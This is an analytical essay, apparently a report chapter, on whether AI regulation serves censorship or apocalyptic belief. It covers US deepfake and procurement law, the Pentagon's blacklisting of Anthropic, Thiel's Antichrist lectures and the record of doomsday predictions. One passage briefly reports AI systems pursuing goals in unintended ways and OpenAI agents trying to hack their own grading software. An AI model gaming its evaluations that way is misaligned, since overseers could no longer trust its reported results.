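### Vance in Paris and the House investigation

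On 11 February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that American AI "will not be co-opted into a tool for authoritarian censorship". He objected to European rules that, in his view, let governments keep adults from opinions those governments consider misinformation. He also raised the charge of regulatory capture, advising governments to ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests safety rules.

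One of his examples was an image generator that had drawn George Washington as a black man. Google had released it in its Gemini chatbot a year earlier, then apologised and stopped it from drawing people. The episode showed that a company's attempt to correct one bias can distort history, and that millions of users might receive the same distortion at once. This supports the second step of the censorship argument but not the others, because nobody has shown that an official asked Google for those pictures.

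The House Judiciary Committee had looked for such requests. Its December 2024 staff report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, cited White House pressure on developers to reduce bias in their models, federal grants for tools that detect misinformation, and cooperation with foreign regulators. It recommended that the government stay out of private decisions about misinformation and bias, and avoid rules that would give officials leverage over developers. The National Science Foundation, which awarded some of the grants, had said in response to an earlier report that it did not engage in censorship and had no role in content policies.

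In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about restricting content in AI products. He did not write to xAI, which was owned by Elon Musk, who was then working for Trump.

The committee established that officials wanted to influence what models produce. A request to reduce racial bias is a request about output, even if the official is thinking of software that ranks job applicants. The public record contains no message asking an AI developer to suppress a lawful political opinion, of the kind the committee found for social media, and no evidence that people proposed safety testing to make such requests easier. Officials might have avoided putting such things in writing, but the same officials had carelessly emailed their demands to Facebook.

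### What the laws regulate

The legal texts are better evidence than anybody's recollection, because a law that is meant to control speech normally has to mention it somewhere.

| Rule | What it covers | Connection with speech |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2839 (2024) | Sharing deceptive AI-made or altered media about elections | Direct: liability depends on the content |
| California's AB 2655 (2024) | Large platforms' handling of election deepfakes | Direct |
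| European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) | Large platforms' risks, including risks to elections and public debate | Partly direct: platforms must reduce those risks |
| Colorado's SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | Discrimination by AI in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Mostly indirect: it may change scores and rankings |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers | Companies must publish information about catastrophic risk |
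| China's rules on generative AI (2023) | What public AI services generate | Direct: output must uphold "core socialist values" |

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The order singled out Colorado's law because it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups. That could happen if the accurate answer to a question, such as one about credit risk, differed between groups. But the law covered decisions that affect someone's job or home, and largely did not apply to chatbots' answers about politics.

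SB 53 is even further from political speech, since none of its provisions concern political opinions, hate speech or misinformation. It defines catastrophic risk by deaths, large-scale damage and a few specific dangers such as biological weapons, and it excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form. A company might still respond by training its model to refuse some questions about viruses, including a biologist's innocent ones.

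Requiring companies to publish information can still raise a free-speech problem. In September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of another California law, AB 587, which made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the state was probably forcing the companies to speak on contested political questions. SB 53 also forces companies to speak, but on subjects such as model security, where the state has a stronger case.

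China is the best example of what critics fear, because it makes censorship part of a safety test. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before they open to the public. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it is supposed to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of acceptable questions, which include some about the political system. A Western testing agency could in principle add questions meant to enforce censorship to a test for biological weapons, but they would be visible in the test, and American companies could challenge them in court.

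The larger risk comes from regulators' discretion. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a New York insurance regulator would have violated the First Amendment if, as alleged, she used her powers over insurers to make them drop the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. On paper, her powers had nothing to do with speech. An AI agency that could hold up any model for unspecified reasons would have the same kind of leverage, whereas SB 53 gives California very little to withhold from developers.

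### The California deepfake cases

Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", published a video in July 2024 that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her presidential campaign. California governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that such voice manipulation "should be illegal". In September he signed AB 2839 and AB 2655, and Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

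AB 2839 banned the malicious distribution of "materially deceptive content" for 120 days before an election and, in special cases, 60 days after it, according to JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024). Anyone who received such content could sue for damages, according to the ruling as quoted in *California Law Restricting “Materially Deceptive” Election-Related Deepfakes Violates First Amendment*, by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented Kohls. Satirists were exempt if they added a label, but in Kohls's video a label of the required size would have filled the screen.

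Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks. He accepted that deepfakes pose significant risks but wrote that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", the Associated Press (2024) reported. In August 2025 he struck it down, finding that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). Laws of this kind must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez agreed that protecting elections was a compelling interest but held that California had less restrictive ways to do it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). His order stops the state from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs, according to Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional,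 Federal Court Rules* (2025).

AB 2655 would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez struck it down earlier in August because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban*. He left the free-speech arguments undecided, so Daily Journal is mistaken in counting the ruling as a second defeat on constitutional grounds. The ruling applied to only two platforms, according to Legal Newsline.

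### Burdening speech and wanting to burden it

A law can restrict speech even if its supporters only wanted to prevent fraud, and it can fail to silence anybody even if that was their aim. American courts mostly examine whether a law restricts speech, rather than what its supporters wanted. Since *United States v. O'Brien* in 1968, the Supreme Court has generally refused to strike down an otherwise valid law because of the legislators' alleged motives. Mendez could therefore judge AB 2839 by its text, without finding out why California had passed it.

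The evidence on why California passed the law is mixed. Newsom's post is unusually good evidence that he wanted to stop a particular piece of satire. But legislators introduced the bill in February 2024, five months before the video appeared and a few weeks after New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. The legislature had an honest reason to act, though Newsom may have had a different reason by the time he signed the bill.

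The evidence clearly shows that deepfake laws burden speech, and it gives some support to the claim that Newsom, at least, wanted them to. For frontier-safety laws, it shows neither a burden on speech, apart from the duty to publish, nor a wish to impose one. Critics who cite *Kohls v. Bonta* against SB 53 are treating a deepfake law and a frontier-safety law as the same because both are California laws about AI. The comparison isn't absurd, since Newsom signed both, but he also vetoed the much stronger SB 1047, which would be an odd choice if he were seeking more control.

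Free-speech groups generally argue that AI restrictions burden speech. The journalist Belanger quotes Jeff Kosseff of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, who called California's law a clear violation of the First Amendment and said government regulation is not an appropriate answer to deepfakes. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argues that the First Amendment protects speech made with AI and that existing laws on fraud and defamation already cover most of the harm. Its president, Greg Lukianoff, told a House subcommittee in February 2024 that he feared regulatory overreach most, because it could limit AI's use in discovering and sharing knowledge.

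Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. If other judges agreed, governments could regulate a model's answers much more freely, and the fear of censorship would have a stronger basis.

### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerns the content of models' answers much more directly than SB 53 does. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology to avoid, and lists critical race theory and "transgenderism" among the related concepts.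 A supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

Supporters can point out that the order covers only what the government buys, and that a government may choose its own tools. The order lets suppliers comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models, and it states that officials should be hesitant to regulate models sold to everyone else. It also responds to a real failure, since Google's image generator had produced inaccurate images.

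However, companies seldom want to train one model for the government and another for the public, so a purchasing rule may change what everybody gets. Someone also has to interpret "neutral", and an official who names only one side's ideas as dogma has already begun interpreting it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, condemned the order for these reasons among others. Biden's officials had asked developers to reduce bias. The order is a stronger case of government seeking to influence output by the test that critics applied to those officials, because money depends on compliance.

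Other Republican officials have objected to particular chatbot answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had supposedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. Bailey was using legal powers to press AI developers over a political opinion, which is close to what the House committee had been looking for.

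### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious case began as a contract dispute. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei that Anthropic had three days to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Formal designations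 under two laws followed in March.

Hegseth also wrote that Anthropic's true objective was to seize a veto over military operations. The claim has some basis, because the company did want to rule out two uses, and a Pentagon official recalled its leaders saying that the military would have to call them for an exception. But Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which someone who wanted control over military operations would have no reason to do.

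Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington, and the two courts disagreed about why the government had acted.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Government-wide ban, ban on contractors' dealings, designation under a 2010 law | Exclusion from Pentagon systems under a 2018 law |
| What the law counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product |
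| Main cause, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful retaliation | Upheld, 2–1 |

Courts usually take little interest in motives, but retaliation cases are an exception. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin asked whether protected speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's actions. Once Anthropic had shown that it was, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. People who accuse others of hidden motives in the AI debate usually don't consider whether those they accuse would have acted the same way without the alleged motive.

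Lin also relied on evidence other than the insults. In a memorandum, the Pentagon attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic's behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic also could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, so the feared sabotage would have been difficult.

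The appeals court in Washington accepted the government's explanation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential term. The majority did not need to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On sabotage, the judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and does not cover a contractor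 that openly enforces its own terms.

The timing partly supports the majority, since Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal. But newspapers had been covering the argument for weeks by then, and Lin noted that the government now says it feared secret tampering whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the danger, and the refusal can't fully explain the designation.

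The rulings also conflict less than they appear to, because the courts were reviewing different measures. A refused contract term is a plausible reason for removing Claude from weapons systems, but a poor one for removing it from the agency that oversees housing finance or for forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Those broader measures look like punishment. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank with no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, criticised the government's "flimsy allegations" and its officials' hostile posts.

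Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing the Pentagon over how it might use AI. Neither court found that the government had punished the company for wanting AI regulation. Amodei thought this was part of the reason, according to an internal memo that reached the press, but the Washington judges specifically rejected the idea.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) supported Anthropic in both courts. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) had co-signers that rarely agree about regulation, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that had opposed SB 53. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, although their employers compete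 with it for government contracts.

The dispute is good evidence that officials with power over an AI company may use that power against a critic, which supports part of the censorship argument and is a reason to limit the discretion of any future AI agency. But it weakens another part of the argument, because these officials belonged to an administration that had campaigned against AI regulation, and they used existing procurement and security laws. Somebody who wanted to control AI companies' speech would therefore not need a new safety law to do so.

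The government has said it will appeal against Lin's ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the other case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

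## The apocalyptic explanation: history and texts

The apocalyptic explanation is that people who call for restricting AI have adopted an old fear about the end of the world, usually without noticing. It doesn't attribute to them a desire for money or power. Scholars of religion were studying the resemblance between religious expectations and ideas about AI long before Marc Andreessen called belief in AI risk a cult, mostly for other purposes.

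The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for an unveiling. Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as Revelation, are books in which a heavenly being shows someone how history will end. Apocalypticism is the expectation that the present order will soon end in a catastrophe that also reveals or settles its meaning. It can be hopeful, and Patheos' *AI and the Apocalyptic Imagination* describes the earliest apocalyptic literature as imagining better worlds. Millenarianism, the expectation of a perfected world to come, takes its name from the thousand-year reign of Christ in Revelation.

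The historian Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) is the classic account of apocalyptic sects in Europe from the 11th century to the 16th, based on chronicles, tracts and similar records. The sects believed that supernatural powers would soon and suddenly save the faithful as a group, on this earth, and change life completely. Cohn thought the idea appealed most to poor people who had lost their place in society. Later historians objected that many believers were educated and fairly secure, including friars who followed the 12th-century abbot Joachim of Fiore.

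Catherine Wessinger later distinguished catastrophic millennialism, in which the old world must collapse before a perfect one arrives, from progressive millennialism, in which the world improves until it is perfect. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik found that secular ideas about the end of the world, such as fear of nuclear war, usually lack any redemption. A fear that AI will simply kill everyone is closer to these secular ideas than to any belief of the sects Cohn studied.

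### Finding the pattern in writing about AI

David Noble, a historian of technology, argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Europeans since the early Middle Ages had seen the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost. He drew on the writings of monks, philosophers and engineers, and traced the idea through to spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI researchers who hoped to free the mind from the body. Noble was criticising enthusiasm for technology, not fear of it, and complained that this faith distracted engineers from ordinary human needs.

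*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compared ancient apocalypses with popular science books about robots and AI, mainly those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Geraci found three elements in both: a feeling of alienation within the world, a desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. In Moravec's version, people escape slow brains and mortal bodies by moving their minds into machines, and intelligence then spreads across the universe in a "Mind Fire". For a 2010 book, Geraci also spent time at a robotics institute and among users of the virtual world Second Life.

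Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to all this. If the resemblance discredits a belief, it discredits the promise of a machine paradise at least as much as the fear of extinction. Geraci also chose popular books, in which scientists speculate more freely than in technical papers, so his findings are weak evidence about AI research in general.

The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork on what she called "existential hope" and "existential despair", and she saw anxiety behind both. For the first, she attended a two-day conference in Britain where 50 or 60 people, mostly young men, discussed using technology to end suffering and perhaps death. For the second, she read LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, without taking part. She picked the two groups as illustrations, so they can't show how common either mood is among people who work on AI.

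Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a "millenarian project" because its ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future. The comparison has become weaker since then, because AI developers release models whose growing abilities other people can measure, whereas a sect waiting for the second coming has nothing to show until it happens.

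The most hostile version of the explanation comes from Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the term TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's own institute, spells out as follows:

- Transhumanism, the wish to improve human bodies and minds through technology.
- Extropianism, an optimistic version of transhumanism from the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that machine intelligence will soon transform everything.
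- Cosmism, in its modern form the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe.
- Rationalist ideology, meaning mainly the ideas of the community around LessWrong.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism, the view that the distant future should count heavily in today's decisions.

In their 2024 paper, which draws on published books, papers and statements, Gebru and Torres trace much of the drive to build human-level AI to the 20th-century eugenics movement. They say the people building it use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Globaia, a website with a guide to the paper, notes that the paper's claim is about ideologies, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

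Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, partly because it covers people who want opposite policies. Kurzweil wants the singularity to come, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the research that might lead to it. Rejecting an idea because some of its intellectual ancestors were eugenicists would be the genetic fallacy, although that ancestry can be a reason to check whether the idea still reflects their prejudices.

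Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols, rather than attempt an all-knowing machine. That would be a large restriction on AI, so they are arguing for restrictions with a religious comparison similar to the one Andreessen uses to argue against them.

### Testing the resemblance

The argument from resemblance usually goes like this:

1. Religious groups have repeatedly expected the world to end soon.
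2. People who warn about AI talk in a similar way.
3. Evidence did not produce the religious expectation.
4. So evidence probably did not produce the fear of AI either.

A resemblance between AI warnings and apocalyptic beliefs is useful evidence against the warnings only if they share features that a warning based on evidence would probably lack. An accurate warning about a global catastrophe would also describe a catastrophe, sound urgent and begin with a small group that most people ignored. Those features are about as likely if the danger is real as if it is imaginary, so they help little in deciding which it is.

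| Feature | Religious movements | People who hope for AI | People who warn about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent date | Often, as with 1260 for Joachim's followers | Kurzweil's 2029 for human-level AI | Often within ten years, usually with a probability |
| Elect group | The faithful | Sometimes the first to adopt the technology | None, if everyone dies |
| Salvation | A perfected world | Long life and abundance | Only if the safety problem is solved |
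| Immunity to disproof | Usually, once believers reinterpret the prophecy | Partial | Partial |
| Forecasts change with evidence | Rarely before the date | Kurzweil has kept his date since 1999 | Several well-known forecasters have changed theirs |

How to judge a predicted date depends on where it came from. Joachim's followers took the year 1260 from the 1,260 days in Revelation, and no observation could have corrected it. AI forecasters mostly extrapolate from the performance of existing models. Their extrapolations may be poor, but later measurements can show that. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, but that the latest language models had led him to expect it in 5 to 20 years. Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario in April 2025 in which AI overtakes its developers in 2027, and by that November he had moved his own estimate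 to about 2030.

Prophets have also postponed their dates. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ's return by March 1844 and settled on 22 October after the first date had failed. Hinton and Kokotajlo, however, changed their dates in advance, and in opposite directions. Yudkowsky's record is less impressive. In 1996, when he was still hoping for the singularity, he predicted it for 2021.

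The people who warn of extinction expect to die with everyone else, so they aren't an elect in the usual sense. But some of them form a close community with its own vocabulary and admired leaders, and members may think they see what outsiders can't. In his 2007 essay "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, drifts towards cultishness unless it keeps resisting, so the drift isn't evidence against the goal. That seems right, but it also entitles outsiders to ask how well his own community has resisted.

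The promise of salvation fits the heads of AI companies better than it fits the pessimists. In October 2024 Dario Amodei published an essay predicting that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10. In the same essay he complained about people who discuss AI as if they were prophets leading others to salvation. Expecting either disaster or a cure for most diseases is fairly close to the old apocalyptic pattern, in which catastrophe and paradise belong to one story. Those outcomes are also roughly what one would expect from a very powerful technology, and people said similar things about atomic energy.

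The most serious charge is that predictions of extinction can't be disproved. No one would be left to confirm such a prediction, and a year without catastrophe is weak evidence against a forecaster who says that the danger begins with more capable models. Safe years can still favour one forecast over another. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 10%, and the ten years pass safely. The first gave that outcome a probability of 10% and the second gave it 90%, so the evidence favours the second forecast by nine to one. It can't refute the second forecast, however, and a much longer safe period might not either.

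Parts of the warning are easier to test than the whole. People who feared AI predicted that capable systems would pursue a badly chosen goal in ways nobody intended, and would tamper with whatever measured their success. The boat that drove in circles fits the first prediction, and the OpenAI agents that tried to hack their own grading software fit the second. If such behaviour had disappeared as models improved, there would be less reason for fear. These results support the claim that AI is difficult to control, but they fall far short of showing that everyone will die.

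The resemblance can therefore show where to look for mistakes. A person raised on stories about the end of the world may find another one too easy to believe, or may defer too much to whoever tells it best. But debunking that person's fear would take evidence that they would have it no matter what AI systems did, and a list of shared features doesn't provide that.

### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

The most openly apocalyptic argument in the dispute is an argument against restrictions. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, has given private lectures on the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. He began in San Francisco in 2025 and went on to Paris, Rome and Nashville. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes enough of the San Francisco series to reconstruct the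 reasoning:

1. Dangerous technologies make people afraid that the world will end.
2. Frightened people accept a world government that promises to control the danger.
3. The Antichrist takes over that government by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters.
4. People who call for global limits on technology are therefore preparing the way for him.

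Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) carried the remark around the world. Thiel was once one of the largest donors to Yudkowsky's institute.

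Thiel also made the argument in print, with Sam Wolfe, in *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay in the conservative religious magazine *First Things*. The essay finds versions of the Antichrist in Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, the comic *Watchmen* and the manga *One Piece*. Its historical example is the period after Hiroshima, when the 1946 film *One World or None* called for international control of atomic energy. Thiel and Wolfe ask whether people must choose between Antichrist and Armageddon, and answer that a Christian should choose neither. So they don't deny that technology could end the world. Like Andreessen's claim about bootleggers, their argument could be right even if every warning about AI is true.

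The second step is the one that can be tested against history, and Thiel and Wolfe's own example counts against it. Fear of nuclear war was intense after 1945, but it did not lead to a world government. Thiel and Wolfe describe President Kennedy's speech of June 1963 as a revival of the one-world idea. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The three governments remained as independent as before, and the Cold War continued. Thiel could answer that controlling AI would require closer surveillance than controlling bombs, because computers are everywhere. That would be a good objection to some proposals for a global pause, but it doesn't depend on any claim about the Antichrist, and it has very little bearing on a law that makes companies publish their safety protocols.

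Thiel's critics point to his interests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, wrote that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. He accepted that the theology may be sincere. His better point is that nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with someone who regards its supporters as servants of evil. But he overstated how much Thiel had put in writing. He wrote that a second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, portrays the Antichrist as a technocrat who builds regulatory regimes and invokes AI risk. That essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and his rival, the theologian Hans Küng, and mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear.

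Religious critics object to Thiel's theology itself. A Religion News Service commentary argues that Paul left the passage Thiel relies on open to interpretation, and that Thiel's reading reveals more about Silicon Valley than about Paul. The Italian bishops' newspaper *Avvenire*, cited in a Fortune article on the Rome lectures (2026), complains that Thiel's description of the Antichrist would fit anyone who sets limits on progress. Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, defends him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* partly by recalling his early bets on Facebook and Donald Trump, but those bets are a reason to trust his judgment on investments rather than theology.

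In Nashville in the autumn of 2026, Thiel alleged more ordinary motives. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports him saying that Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular, and that the pope needed a distraction from the Church's sexual abuse scandals. His reported remarks include no evidence for either claim. He also said that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many of the people working on AI.

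Thiel's argument does badly on the tests applied to people who warn about AI. He predicts a world-historical enemy within the century but names nothing that would show the prediction to be wrong. He spoke for about six hours over four Mondays in Nashville, and Motycka reports in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that he finished without identifying such an enemy.

### What happened to Dorothy Martin's followers

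People who compare fear of AI to a religious movement often add that believers will grow more fervent when the disaster fails to arrive. The usual source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who believed she received messages from outer space, predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. The psychologists and their hired observers secretly joined the group. By their account, the group had avoided publicity before the date but began eagerly seeking converts when no flood came. Festinger developed this into cognitive dissonance, the theory that people try to reduce the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

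Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used archival records to reach the opposite conclusion, that Martin recanted, her group dissolved and its attempts to convert people stopped. Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan had become available only that year. Kelly told Bunk, a history site, that they contained evidence of clearly unethical manipulation by the researchers. Riecken had quickly gained high status in the group, whose members called him "Brother Henry". If the observers were helping to lead the movement, its behaviour after the prophecy failed isn't good evidence about movements that nobody has infiltrated.

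*Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a report in The Debrief, according to which Kelly has exposed many ethical breaches but has not overturned the theory. Martin also seems to have given up the prediction but not the beliefs behind it, since she went on reporting messages from space for decades under another name. Many laboratory experiments also support cognitive dissonance, so the theory does not depend on one small group in 1954.

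Other researchers had already found that groups react differently to failed prophecies. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group that spent 42 days in underground shelters awaiting a nuclear attack. The members kept their faith afterwards but didn't try to convert anyone. A 1985 article, which The Journalist's Resource summarises, concluded that believers may decide a failed prophecy came true spiritually and so not regard it as a failure.

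The research gives no firm basis for predicting how people who fear AI would react if 2030 passed without a catastrophe. Some might reinterpret their forecasts, as religious groups have done, and others might take jobs in another field. Either way, the evidence about AI would come from the years without a catastrophe rather than from how these people reacted.

### Which predictions belong in the comparison

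A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so they are probably wrong about AI. An essay for the Social Science Research Council discusses the fear of AI alongside a list of dates on which people expected an apocalypse.

A list of past doomsday predictions is a biased sample, because nobody would be alive to add a correct prediction of extinction. This matters less than it might seem, since most of the predictions on the list were worthless for other reasons. Adding another hundred dates calculated from scripture would not make a forecast based on computer science any less likely. The argument from past failures depends on a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the AI forecast for their success rate to be informative, and the candidates give very different rates.

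Technology panics are a more natural comparison for fears about AI than religious predictions are. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, popularised the word "technopanic" in a 2013 article about exaggerated fears of new media, such as violent video games. He blamed these fears on nostalgia, the appeal of bad news and groups that benefit from alarm. In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a "Sisyphean cycle" in which a new technology worries the public, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start again from nothing. By the time they learn something, the public is worrying about a newer technology. One of her examples is a 1941 study that declared more than half of the children in it severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film.

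Orben mainly complains that the research comes too late to be useful, which does not show that the fears are baseless. Her examples also concern what media do to young people, so they are a good comparison for proposals to keep children away from chatbots but a poor one for the fear that AI could help somebody make a biological weapon. And people call an alarm a "panic" only after it has turned out to be false, so a list of past panics leaves out the warnings that proved right, such as the early ones about asbestos and leaded petrol.

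Technical warnings have a mixed record. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987. In a simulation published in 2009, about two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065 if the gases were never limited. Most people never noticed any harm because governments acted on the warning.

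In that case, DuPont, the largest manufacturer of the gases, also had a commercial motive to support restrictions, because it was better placed than many rivals to sell substitutes. It had opposed regulation for years, then came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Historians still argue about how much the motive influenced its decision, but the chemistry was right either way.

The year-2000 bug is harder to judge. Many computers stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong, partly because programmers found and fixed real faults. But countries that had prepared far less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. Nuclear war is even harder to judge. It has not happened since 1945, and nobody knows how much of that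 is due to deterrence, treaties or luck.

Some technical warnings were wrong, so citing only ozone and the year-2000 bug is as selective as citing only failed messiahs. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, but better crops helped to prevent that.

People worried about AI have noticed how easy it is to pick a convenient reference class, and on LessWrong they call the resulting argument "reference class tennis". Scott Alexander made a related reply in 2024 to people who point out that earlier generations feared coffee. He argued that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which nobody doubted. To show more than that, a critic has to say what made the fear of coffee wrong and why the same applies to the fear of AI.

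Fear of AI probably belongs with the technical warnings, though it has less theory behind it than the best of them. It comes largely from people who work on the technology, and experiments can partly test the mechanisms they describe. But Molina and Rowland could use established chemistry to estimate how much ozone would disappear. No comparable theory predicts what a system more capable than its developers will do, which is why informed people's estimates of the chance of extinction range from almost zero to almost certain.

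Genetic engineering may be the closest precedent. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and replaced the pause with strict safety rules. The feared accidents did not occur, and within a few years the American authorities had relaxed most of the rules. The biologists had probably overestimated the danger, which delayed their research somewhat. Overestimating the danger of AI would do more harm, because so much money and research now depends on it, but underestimating the danger could be much worse.

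## Surveys and experiments on belief and persuasion

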